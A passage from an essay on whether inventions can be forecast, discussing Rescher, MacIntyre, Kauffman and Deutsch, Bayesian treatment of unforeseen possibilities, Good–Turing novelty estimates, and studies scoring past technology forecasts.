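Nicholas Rescher made a related argument about science as a whole in a 2012 paper on future knowledge. He sees no difficulty in predicting that scientists will make a discovery, only in saying what it will be. Missing concepts also limit the questions people can ask. People in the ancient world did not know that their swords contained carbon, because they had no concept of carbon, and they could not even have asked about the half-life of californium. A missing concept also prevents people from forecasting an invention's effects. In another work, quoted in First Things' *What Science Cannot Know*, Rescher says that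 the Romans could not have predicted how computers would affect society because they had never thought of computers.

Rescher adds that researchers often find things they were not looking for. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally injected some chickens with a weakened culture. They fell ill and recovered, and when he later gave them a dose strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. He had found that weakened germs could protect animals from disease. A forecast based on the stated aims of his project would have missed this discovery.

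According to Rescher's principle, the more detailed a forecast is, the less secure it is. In his example, an observer who estimates a tree's height at 25 feet can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and virtually certain that it is between 15 and 35. Each range includes the one before, so it cannot be less probable. The principle is reliable only when one forecast includes the other. For example, "the sun will rise at 6.42 tomorrow" is more detailed than "it will rain at some point tomorrow", but usually much more secure.

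His historical example misdates a book. He says that shortly after Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs in the "1950 book" *Science and Life*, the physicist Robert Millikan called it highly improbable that there was any appreciable amount of atomic energy to tap. The date cannot be right, since Millikan, a Nobel laureate, would hardly have written this five years after Hiroshima. Soddy's *Science and Life* (1920) has that year on its title page, The Online Books Page's *More about Frederick Soddy* lists editions from 1920 and 1926, and The Spectator (1920) reviewed the book on 17 July 1920. "Shortly after" may also be wrong, because Millikan was writing about energy supplies in *Available Energy* (1928), eight years after the book came out.

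With the date corrected, the example makes better sense, but it supports only part of Rescher's case. He uses it to show that even eminent scientists forecast badly, and Millikan did. But Soddy, who had no concept of fission either, correctly described what the invention would do without knowing how it would work. *The Central Role of Energy in Soddy's Holistic and Critical Approach* (Trenn, 1979) quotes his 1915 remark that control of atomic energy could virtually give anyone who wanted it "a private sun of his own".

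### Function without mechanism

Soddy's success is a problem for the first step of MacIntyre's argument, that predicting an invention requires saying what it is. One of MacIntyre's own examples, about predicting decisions, shows how a prediction can avoid this requirement. A chess player knows that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame, and he learns that his brother faced his present position yesterday. He can then predict his move under the description "the same move as my brother", but not whether he will move his knight or his bishop.

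A forecaster can likewise describe an invention by what it does. "Something that lets one person push a load of ore with a tenth of the effort" describes the wheel and axle, and a Stone Age speaker could have said it without having the concept of either. This is an arrival prediction, and the forecaster can explain it without inventing the device.

MacIntyre would probably call this mere foretelling, which he distinguishes from rationally grounded prediction. He puts Verne in the same class as Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess. But having good grounds for a forecast is separate from having the concept of the mechanism. Mother Shipton had no evidence, whereas Soddy, like Wells's professor, could point to radium, which according to The Spectator gives out enough heat to bring its own weight of water from freezing to boiling.

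Functional descriptions also require concepts, so a forecaster who starts from today's needs will miss inventions that meet needs nobody has yet. People have always needed to carry loads, keep warm and cure diseases, so a forecaster in almost any century could describe an invention that would help. But nobody in 1914 could have asked for a filter for unwanted email. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, major scientific revolutions supposedly change the goals of research as well.

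### Kauffman's screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has tried to show that nobody could ever list these possibilities. In *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution*, Kauffman (2014) asks the reader to list every use of a screwdriver, such as turning a screw, opening a tin of paint or stabbing an attacker. He claims that the uses are infinite and, unlike the whole numbers, have no natural order. He infers that no algorithm can list them all or, in general, find a new one.

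The argument comes from Kauffman's work on evolution. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) gives the example of the swim bladder, a gas-filled organ that helps a fish control its depth. It became possible once lungfish existed, because evolution could put a lung to a new use. The swim bladder then gave other organisms a new place to live. Kauffman calls whatever is one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible", and holds that each step changes which steps are possible next. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) extends this argument to the economy.

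His favourite industrial example is a story about the first tractors, which he reports as "said to be" true. The engine was so heavy that it broke every chassis the engineers put it on. Then one engineer noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis.

The claim about lists is wrong if taken literally, because any use that a person can describe in English is a string of letters and spaces. A program could print every string of one character, then every string of two, and so on, eventually printing a description of every such use. The list would be worthless in practice because there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of a hundred characters, nearly all of them nonsense, and the program could not identify which of the rest describe something that works. Even so, an algorithm that cannot find every new use might still find some.

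Many inventions recombine known parts, so people can describe them in advance, but picking them out is still hard because there are so many ways to combine the parts. A thousand known components make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. The tractor engineers had the concepts of an engine block and a chassis, so MacIntyre's argument does not cover their solution, yet they apparently did not foresee it.

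Kauffman draws the stronger conclusion in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) that nobody can assign probabilities to the possibilities, because nobody knows the full set of them. If that were true of inventions, a forecaster could not justify any probability for her catch-all.

### An idea is not yet an invention

MacIntyre's third step, that working out the concept is making the invention, is also weaker than his example of the wheel makes it seem. A skilled woodworker can get much of the way to making a wheel from a clear description, but Szilard had a clear description of a neutron chain reaction and was still far from producing one, because he had to find an element that would sustain it.

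Before the discovery of fission, "someone will show that a neutron chain reaction works" was a prediction about the content of an invention that did not yet exist. MacIntyre's argument therefore applies to the moment when someone first thinks of an idea, and does not rule out forecasting whether or when the idea will work. Such forecasts are often the ones that matter to a government that wants to know which weapons it will face in ten years, since many of the relevant ideas may already be in print.

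How much the argument rules out therefore depends on how long an idea takes to become a working device. If that usually takes thirty years, most of what people will be using in twenty years already exists as an idea somewhere, but hardly any of it does if the usual time is one year.

### Telling in advance

The argument applies to predictions about the content of inventions whose central concept nobody has yet formed. A forecaster would like to know beforehand whether the invention she is trying to predict is one of these.

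A forecaster can sometimes find out that a need doesn't require a new concept. When she can describe a method that would meet the need if it worked, existing concepts may be enough. For example, she may have four candidate methods for storing summer electricity. Even then, the first method developed may be a fifth that depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

It is much harder to establish that a need does require a new concept. Being unable to think of a method is poor evidence, as the work of the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford shows. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence of their day supported those theories as well as the ones they accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, suggested that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive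 organs and pass that part's traits to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both grow from the same inherited material.

Stanford concludes that people should be cautious about believing today's fundamental theories, since there are probably good alternatives that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a forecaster's list of methods is probably incomplete, even if every expert has contributed to it. How incomplete is unclear, because there are far more scientists today than in Darwin's time, so they may overlook less, and a record of missed theories may not carry over to missed inventions. But Stanford's cases do not show that the missing ideas were out of reach, since Darwin could have formed the idea he lacked.

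Physical limits are better evidence. Wells's professor credited uranium with about 400,000 times as much energy as the same weight of coal. No chemical reaction comes close to that, so anyone who accepted the figure in 1914 could rule out burning and every other chemical reaction as the method of releasing the energy, but could not tell from that alone what the method would be.

It also doesn't show that the method would need a radically new concept. Physicists in 1914 knew that atoms have a nucleus, and chemists knew of reactions in which each step sets off another. Someone could have written, in the words of the time, "an uncharged particle breaks a nucleus, which releases more such particles", but would have had no reason to prefer that sentence to countless others. Even in hindsight, it is hard to say whether the chain reaction was a radically new concept or a combination of existing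 ones that nobody had a reason to try.

A forecaster cannot know beforehand whether an invention can be described in existing words. To show that no such description will do, she would have to check all of them or already know the answer. In most cases, her difficulty is that she cannot tell which of a huge number of possible descriptions is right, though she could in principle assign a probability to each. MacIntyre conceded that researchers can explain how often discoveries occur in a given period, and cited work on this going back to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Researchers can study these frequencies without saying what the next discovery will be.

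## Giving a probability to discoveries nobody has thought of

A forecaster who expects an unknown method to turn up may want to give that catch-all possibility a probability, such as 30%. Popper's proofs don't rule this out, but David Deutsch, a physicist and follower of Popper, holds that the figure is meaningless, however carefully she arrives at it.

### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation, one that accounts for what people observe and is hard to change while still doing so. Prophecy is claiming to know what nobody can yet know. *The Unknowable Future*, from noah's notes, quotes the book's central claim that no good explanation can predict the outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", of anything that new knowledge will significantly affect.

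In an interview with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch illustrates this claim with the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast how people would produce energy. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could be a source of power, so the forecast would have left out nuclear energy. If the forecaster had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming, he might have concluded that people would burn far less coal and oil by the middle of the century, and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. He would still have been wrong, because he could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power. Knowing about one future discovery may not help much if later ideas, including political and moral ones, can cancel its effects.

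Deutsch does accept some probabilities. He told Walker that astronomers can estimate the chance that something from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth within a thousand years, because they have a good explanation of how the asteroids there move. They have no such explanation for objects from outside the solar system, so he thinks they can't estimate the chance that one of those will hit. He also rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, because whether one happens depends heavily on what people will learn.

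Some critics of AI forecasts rely on this argument. Brett Hall, who makes a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, has criticised at length *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes, stage by stage, how AI might automate AI research. On this view, nobody can extrapolate the creation of knowledge from past trends, and forecasters who admit that their dates may be wrong are still assuming that the discoveries will come. The criticism is fair against anyone who claims to know the sequence of future ideas. Whether it also counts against a forecaster who gives a 20% chance to an unspecified discovery depends on Deutsch's stronger claim about probability.

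Deutsch himself makes judgements about future knowledge. He says people might one day learn how to move Mars and want to, which would spoil astronomers' predictions of its orbit. He still trusts those predictions, because human life would have to change extremely before people interfered. He would call this an explanation whose rivals have failed under criticism, rather than a probability. But someone betting that nobody will have moved Mars by a given year would presumably want better odds for 3000 than for 2100, because people will have had more time to learn how.

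### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians use probabilities to measure how strongly a person expects something, given what she knows. In a 2011 talk in Oxford, David Deutsch argued that probability can model Russian roulette but not humanity's future. In *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a discussion of the talk on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that dice and gun chambers have no special quality that people lack. People use probability to reason from incomplete information, which includes not knowing what others will discover.

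Another commenter described a way to extract a probability from anyone. Offer a person a choice between two bets, one that pays £p if a statement is true and one that pays £q if it is false. If she cares only about her expected winnings, she will be indifferent when

P(true) = q / (p + q)

Suppose a forecaster is judging the statement "within twenty years, someone will find a cheap way to store summer electricity until winter". If she is indifferent between a bet that pays £4 if the statement is true and one that pays £1 if it is false, her probability for it is 20%. She can give this probability without knowing what the method would be.

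This shows she can assign a probability, but not that anyone should trust it. The same procedure would produce a number from someone who had never heard of batteries. Deutsch could accept that the number measures her willingness to bet and still deny that it describes anything about the future.

He also objects to Bayesian reasoning more generally, because he thinks scientific theories don't have probabilities at all. He cites a proof that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in the 1980s. Suppose a theory H has a probability of 20% and implies an observation E, which has a probability of 50%. Observing E doubles the probability of H to 40%. The proof divides H into two claims, "H or E" and "H or not E", which together are equivalent to H. Observing E makes the first claim certain, but lowers the probability of the second from 70% (20% for H plus 50% for not-E) to 40%. Popper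 and Miller treat the second claim as the part of the theory that goes beyond the evidence, and conclude that the evidence counts against it.

The arithmetic is right, but it is less clear that "H or not E" fits that description. Either way, someone betting on H cares that its probability has doubled. The proof also has little bearing on whether someone will meet a need by a certain date, because that is an event, like an asteroid strike, and Deutsch accepts that some events have probabilities.

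The commenters' most useful suggestion was to give some probability to outcomes like "technological solution that does away with problem X". This is a prediction that a solution will arrive, so Deutsch's point that nobody can describe the solution is not an objection to it. One participant, in a longer copy of *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, compared it to expecting a good chess program to win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison works best where there is a track record, because people expect the program to win based on its past wins. A forecaster needs similar evidence about discoveries.

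### Averaging over what one might learn

The Bayesian's main tool for dealing with future discoveries is the *law of iterated expectations*. Under this law, the probability a person gives to something today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to give it later, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is:

P(today) = expected value of P(later)

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether engineers will reach some target by 2040. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough in the next few years. If it comes, she will put the probability of reaching the target at 80%, and if it doesn't, at 35%. Her probability today must therefore be

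(0.20 × 0.80) + (0.80 × 0.35) = 0.16 + 0.28 = 0.44

or 44%. She has not said what the breakthrough is, and the calculation has no place for a description of it.

If she gives any other figure today, her beliefs are inconsistent, and a bookmaker could exploit this. Suppose she says 40% but keeps her other numbers. She should then be willing to sell, for £40, a ticket that pays £100 if engineers reach the target. She should also be willing to pay £9 for a ticket that pays £45 if the breakthrough comes, because 20% of £45 is £9. A bookmaker who makes both trades has spent £31 overall. If the breakthrough comes, he pays her £45 and sells the target ticket back to her for £80, which she then considers a fair price. If it doesn't come, he sells the ticket back for £35. He makes £4 either way, which is the gap between 40% and 44% on a £100 ticket.

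The law also bears on Deutsch's claim that forecasts of the unknowable are biased towards bad outcomes. A commenter in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* called it inconsistent to expect the future to be better than one expects. If the forecaster believes that discoveries she can't imagine will probably raise her figure, she should raise it now, until she can't tell which way it will move.

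That is right about her own figure, but Deutsch may still be right about other people's. Someone who adds up only the storage methods they can name will give 40% where a forecaster with a catch-all gives 70%, and a reader can tell that the 40% is too low. *Book Review*, a summary of Deutsch's book, cites Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted mass famines within a decade. Deutsch calls this prophecy because it ignored the growth of knowledge. A Bayesian would say that Ehrlich gave too little weight to the possibility that farmers would learn to grow more food. These explanations are similar, but the Bayesian thinks a better forecast was available.

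New knowledge can also lower the figure, as in Deutsch's story about nuclear power. Suppose the forecaster sees a 10% chance that researchers will find an obstacle that cuts the probability of reaching the target to 10%. If the chance of the breakthrough stays at 20%, there is a 70% chance of neither, and her figure for today becomes

(0.20 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.70 × 0.35) = 0.415

or 41.5%. *The Beginning of Infinity* accuses both blind optimists and blind pessimists of claiming to know unknowable things about future knowledge. Someone who includes both possibilities makes neither mistake, although her weights may still be bad.

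The law does not supply the weights. In the simpler example, a 3% chance of a breakthrough gives an answer of about 36%, and a 30% chance gives 48.5%. All three sets of beliefs are consistent. If the forecaster has no idea how likely a breakthrough is, she can say only that her answer lies between 35% and 80%. This range may still be useful, for instance to a government that would act on any probability above 30%.

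She also has to explain how she knows that a breakthrough she can't describe would raise the probability to 80%. She could define a breakthrough as any discovery that would do this, which makes the 80% true by definition. But the 20% is then harder to justify, because she couldn't tell from a history of famous discoveries how many of them would have made this particular target so likely.

### A possibility without content

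Joe Walker reminded Deutsch that Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, thought the theory sensible only in "small worlds", where a person can consider every possibility before acting. A forecaster can try to make any world small by listing the possibilities she can think of and adding a catch-all, "something else". This completes the list, but Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) explain in *New Theory about Old Evidence* that Bayesian reasoning requires more than a complete list.

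A Bayesian learns from evidence by comparing how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, so she needs every hypothesis to imply probabilities for what she might observe. The catch-all hypothesis implies none, because it is only the claim that the listed hypotheses are false.

Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine a food inspector who tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. If the kitchen takes the proper precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. She tests five dishes and all five are positive. The chance of this is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, in a careless kitchen and 1 in 10 billion in a careful one. It then occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

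Suppose that before the tests she gave 49.5% to a careful kitchen, 49.5% to a careless one and 1% to "something else", and that all five tests then came back positive. If "something else" means contaminated strips, which make five positives certain, its probability rises to about 98%. If it means a fault that makes each test positive half the time, its probability rises to about 66%. If it means a fault that makes every test negative, its probability falls to zero. Until she has thought of a specific fault, she has no reason to prefer any of these answers, so she can't update the probability of "something else" even though she gave it a precise starting value.

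The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that people should keep a catch-all to show an open mind, but give it no number. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this idea by using a set of probability assignments instead of the single one that ordinary Bayesians use. This reflects what the inspector doesn't know, but it limits what a forecaster can say. If the catch-all for storing summer electricity has no number, she can still say that her four named methods are equally likely to come first, but she can't say how likely it is that any method will arrive, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to build more power stations.

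Her position is better than the inspector's in one respect. "Some unlisted method will meet the need within twenty years" implies that the need will be met, which is all an arrival prediction requires. The difficulty returns when she has to revise her probability. If ten years pass and nobody has found an unlisted method, she should probably lower her 30%, but how far depends on whether such methods tend to come early or late. The catch-all doesn't specify that, so she needs other evidence, such as how long people took to find comparable methods in the past.

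### When the list changes

Forecasters sometimes think of a possibility they had not considered before. This *awareness growth* differs from ordinary learning, in which a person finds out which of the possibilities she has already considered is true. The standard Bayesian rule covers only ordinary learning, because a possibility she has not considered has no probability to revise.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*. When a person becomes aware of something new, the ratios between the probabilities of her old possibilities should stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence (2019)* states the rule as

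P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F)

where P₀ is her probability before the change, P₁ her probability after it, and E and F are any two events she was already aware of.

Suppose a forecaster with no catch-all gives each of four storage methods a 10% chance and gives "nothing works in time" 60%. A colleague then mentions a fifth method she had never thought of, and she gives it 12%. Under the rule, she multiplies each of the other probabilities by 0.88. Each old method falls to 8.8% and "nothing works in time" falls to 52.8%, so failure is still six times as likely as any one of the four. The probability that some method works in time rises from 40% to 47.2%.

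A forecaster who already has a 30% catch-all can take the new method's 12% from it, leaving 18% for methods still unknown and the rest of her list unchanged. The philosopher John Earman described this as shaving new theories off the catch-all. It fits the law of iterated expectations well, because the total probability of the originally unlisted methods stays at 30% when one of them is named.

Earman was not satisfied with it, partly because later theories get smaller and smaller probabilities. In the storage example, the fifth method took two-fifths of the catch-all. If each later method takes the same share, the sixth gets 7.2%, the seventh gets about 4.3%, and after ten new methods the catch-all has fallen below 0.2%. The forecaster is then almost certain that there will be no more surprises, despite having met ten. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that their own version avoids Earman's objections.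 It also keeps the ratios between old hypotheses, but it does not start from a single fixed number for the catch-all.

Their version also allows old evidence to count in favour of a new theory, as the five positive tests do for the inspector's idea about the strips. This can go wrong, because someone can keep inventing theories to fit the results they already have. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism (2021)* shows that the proposal loses a standard Bayesian guarantee, that a person's probabilities will eventually settle on the true hypothesis if she considered it from the start. The paper offers a modified version that preserves a form of the guarantee. Forecasters face a similar risk, because anyone can devise a theory of innovation that fits every past invention, and that fit is weak evidence that the theory will fit the next one.

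The rule about ratios also has counterexamples. Suppose the forecaster gives 10% to storing the energy as hydrogen and 10% to storing it as heat in sand. She knows of one way to make the hydrogen, by passing a current through water, and then thinks of another, using bacteria. Nobody has told her that it works, but it would give hydrogen another chance of coming first, so she might reasonably raise hydrogen to 15% and leave sand at 10%, which changes the ratio from 1:1 to 3:2.

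Someone defending the rule could reply that she has changed the meaning of "hydrogen". Hydrogen made by the old process still has 10%, the same as sand, so the ratio between her old possibilities hasn't changed. But then she has to decide which old possibilities the new idea affects before she can apply the rule, and the rule doesn't help her decide. *Unforeseen Evidence* accepts that becoming aware of something can itself be informative, so it divides the change into an expansion of the list, which preserves the ratios, and an ordinary Bayesian update, which may not.

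### Estimating the chance of something new

If shaving leaves a forecaster too sure that she has seen everything, she needs a way to let past surprises count in favour of future ones. Statisticians developed methods for this while studying how to estimate the number of species that biologists have not yet found. The best known is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, who had worked with him on breaking German codes. If N is the number of items observed so far, and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

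chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

A biologist who has caught 100 butterflies, including ten species caught only once, should estimate about a 10% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught.

To see why this works, suppose we remove each butterfly from the collection in turn and check whether its species appears among the other 99. For ten of the 100 it does not, because each is the only specimen of its species. If the next butterfly is caught in the same place and in the same way, there is no reason to expect its chance of belonging to a new species to be very different from 10%.

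The estimate also doesn't require describing the unseen species. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2024) applies the same idea to inventors and funding agencies. An agency can give a probability to "the next project will produce something novel" or "the next project will repeat the kind of result we got third", even though it can't give one to a particular technology that it can't conceive of. It labels each kind of result by when it first appeared, and it doesn't need names for kinds that haven't appeared yet.

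Suppose a forecaster sorts twenty past discoveries about energy storage by method. Nine concern batteries, five concern heat, three concern hydrogen, and compressed air, flywheels and lifted weights have one each. Three methods appear exactly once, so the chance that the next discovery involves a new method is 3/20, or 15%.

Another forecaster could sort the same twenty discoveries into only three broad kinds, chemical, thermal and mechanical, and count twelve, five and three. No kind appears just once, so her estimate is zero. A third forecaster might distinguish every material and device, separating lithium batteries from lead ones and hot sand from hot bricks. She ends up with fourteen kinds, ten of which appear once, so her estimate is 50%.

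The forecasters answered different questions, so none of them has made a mistake. A discovery that the third forecaster counts as new may be just another battery to the first. A 15% chance of "something new" therefore means little until the forecaster explains what would count as new. She should choose the kinds before looking at the answer, and for a reason that matters to the forecast. If she wants to know whether existing factories will still be useful, she might count two devices as different kinds when the same factory can't make both.

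The estimate of zero is hard to believe, since twenty discoveries are not enough to show that no fourth kind exists. Other rules avoid it by including an initial expectation of novelty. According to Schipper, the oldest explicit rule is probably the one that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan published in 1838. After N items, it puts the chance of a new kind at 1/(N + 1), whatever those items were. The statisticians Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell studied a more flexible rule in the 1990s:

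chance of a new kind = (αk + θ) / (N + θ)

Here k is the number of kinds seen so far. A larger θ means a stronger initial expectation of novelty. The parameter α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how much past novelty raises the expectation of more. De Morgan's rule is the case where α is 0 and θ is 1. The table applies all three rules to the twenty discoveries, with α set at 0.5 and θ at 1 for the last column.

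| How the forecaster sorts the discoveries | Kinds seen | Kinds seen once | Good–Turing | De Morgan | Pitman and Zabell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, thermal or mechanical | 3 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| By method | 6 | 3 | 15% | 5% | 19% |
| By material and device | 14 | 10 | 50% | 5% | 38% |

Under Pitman and Zabell's rule, with these settings, a surprise makes the next surprise more likely. In the bottom row, the chance of novelty rises from 38.1% to 38.6% if the next discovery is of a new kind, and falls to 36.4% if it isn't. A forecaster who subtracts the probability of each new method from a fixed catch-all would instead lower her figure after each surprise. But the record of twenty discoveries does not establish that α should be 0.5. Schipper proves that one can work out a person's α and θ from the bets she is willing to make, provided that her preferences meet certain conditions.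 These numbers describe her beliefs precisely, but Deutsch could again object that they describe only her beliefs.

All three rules also assume that the order of the discoveries doesn't matter. Schipper justifies the assumption for cases in which each round of research follows the same procedure. If three discoveries belong to two kinds, for example, the forecaster must think it as likely that the first two are alike as that the last two are. This is reasonable for butterflies caught in one meadow on one afternoon, but often not for discoveries made over decades of research. In the record sorted by method, the Good–Turing estimate is 15% whether compressed air, flywheels and lifted weights were the first three discoveries or the last three, although a forecaster would surely expect more novelty if all three had appeared recently.

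Deutsch raises a related objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn in which most are white and harmless but a black one would destroy civilisation. Deutsch told Walker that each white ball drawn reduces the number of black ones, because new knowledge helps people protect themselves from dangers they don't yet know about. He may be too optimistic, since some discoveries make others more dangerous, but he is right that drawing from the urn changes its contents. If Kauffman is right that each invention makes others possible, the urn also gains balls of new colours, and past draws become a worse guide the further ahead a forecaster looks.

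The estimate is also a chance per discovery, so it can't be used alone to predict when a new kind will arrive. If the chance of novelty stayed at 15% and the discoveries were independent, there would be an 80% chance of at least one new kind among the next ten (1 − 0.85¹⁰), but those ten might take two years or thirty. A new kind of storage might also be too expensive to be useful, so the forecaster would still have to estimate how often new kinds are cheap enough to store summer electricity until winter.

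## How well people and computer models have named coming inventions

A forecaster can estimate how often new methods appear without naming any of them. But governments and companies usually want names, and forecasters have given them many lists, some of which are now old enough to check.

### Checking old forecasts

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, counted about 45 of these forecasts as accurate. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A 3 meant that the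 innovation had not happened yet but still might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He thinks this is because forecasters in 1967 could already see that the equipment was getting steadily cheaper and more capable.

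The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread use of computers in business, direct broadcasts from satellites to homes, and many uses for lasers. Engineers had already built computers, communication satellites and lasers by 1967, so these forecasts were mostly about how cheap, capable and common existing inventions would become. They provide little evidence on whether anyone can name a method that nobody has found.

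The four worst-rated forecasts were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, cheap defence against ballistic missiles, and the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation and mining. Kahn and Wiener knew what the last invention was, since American engineers had already dug a large crater with a nuclear explosive in 1962, but their forecast failed because hardly anyone adopted the method.

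They were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree that 90–95% of these innovations were very likely. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they put everything on the main list above 83%, in which case they should have expected at least 83 successes. On a milder reading, they gave 90–95 of the hundred perhaps a 65–90% chance each. Even at the bottom of both ranges, they should have expected about 59 successes.

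It is harder to say how much skill the 45 successes required. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred innovations, so there is no standard of comparison.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts made by different methods. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest number of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods, which rely on data rather than opinion, were more accurate overall. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. The experts may have done well partly because they chose safer events to predict.

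In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) counted a forecast as a success only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those that looked further ahead did, even though the rule gives distant forecasts a wider margin. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so simply adding a few years to such forecasts would not correct them.

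Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, found that forecasts of military technology were much more accurate. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from works, including a novel, that five authors had written in the 1990s. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, usually scoring it 0 or 1 but sometimes in between. The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technologies did better. Those about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, protection and vehicles.

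Much of the gap between 76% and 14% probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use by 2020. A forecast could therefore get full marks even if the technology arrived fifteen years early, which Fye and colleagues would have scored as a failure. Kott and Perconti also left out vague forecasts and turned statements that a technology might be available into claims that it would be.

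Many of the 81 forecasts concern devices whose principle was already public. One was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, but the V-22 Osprey, which has them, had first flown in 1989. Most of the assessors gave this forecast half marks. The list also combines forecasts from people who disagreed. One was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship, and another was that such guns would not be available on ground or air platforms. A government reading both in 2000 would have had to choose between them, so the average of 0.76 does not show how well any single adviser would have served it.

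Kott and Perconti also describe a forecasting exercise that is easier to compare with chance. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill, though they were judging developments that somebody had already described.

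### Inventions that were not on the list

All of these researchers measured how much of what forecasters had written came true. None measured how many of the period's important inventions the forecasters had named. Kott and Perconti consider this a far more profound limitation than their problems with scoring, and say that failing to forecast a technology is as serious as forecasting one that never comes.

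Suppose a forecaster names ten inventions, and eight of them arrive on time. Twenty inventions from the same period turn out to be important, and she named five of them.

| | On her list | Not on her list |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived and proved important | 5 | 15 |
| Arrived but proved minor | 3 | not counted |
| Did not arrive | 2 | not counted |

Eight of the ten inventions on her list arrived, so its *precision* is 80%. But the list included only five of the twenty important inventions, so its *recall* is 25%. Albright, Fye and Kott and their colleagues measured only precision, which a forecaster can raise by sticking to safe choices such as improvements to existing devices. A cautious forecaster may therefore score higher than a bold one who foresaw more of the important inventions.

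Recall is harder to measure, because someone has to decide which inventions were important and how detailed a forecast must be to count as predicting them. Kahn and Wiener predicted cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". A judge might credit them with foreseeing the internet because they described its function, or count it as an omission because they didn't describe computers splitting messages into packets and passing them on.

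How forecasters make their lists may also leave out some kinds of invention. The National Research Council found that many lists came from workshops or surveys made up largely of experts from Western, English-speaking countries, most of them over 40, and warned that this may introduce biases. The popular Delphi method may make such omissions more likely. According to the National Research Council, organisers send experts a questionnaire, show them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and invite them to revise their own, repeating this until the answers settle. Some researchers think this search for agreement loses valuable information. An expert who alone thinks of an unusual possibility has to stick with it through several rounds of seeing that nobody else agrees.

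### Simultaneous discoveries

Separate inventors often arrive at what looks like the same invention, which suggests that technology could have developed in only a limited range of directions. So if forecasters miss many important inventions, it is less likely to be because technology could have developed in almost any direction.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, photography and the telephone. They argued that such inventions become more or less inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 cases with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science. He argued that many discoveries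 seem to have only one author because other researchers give up when they see that someone has published first.

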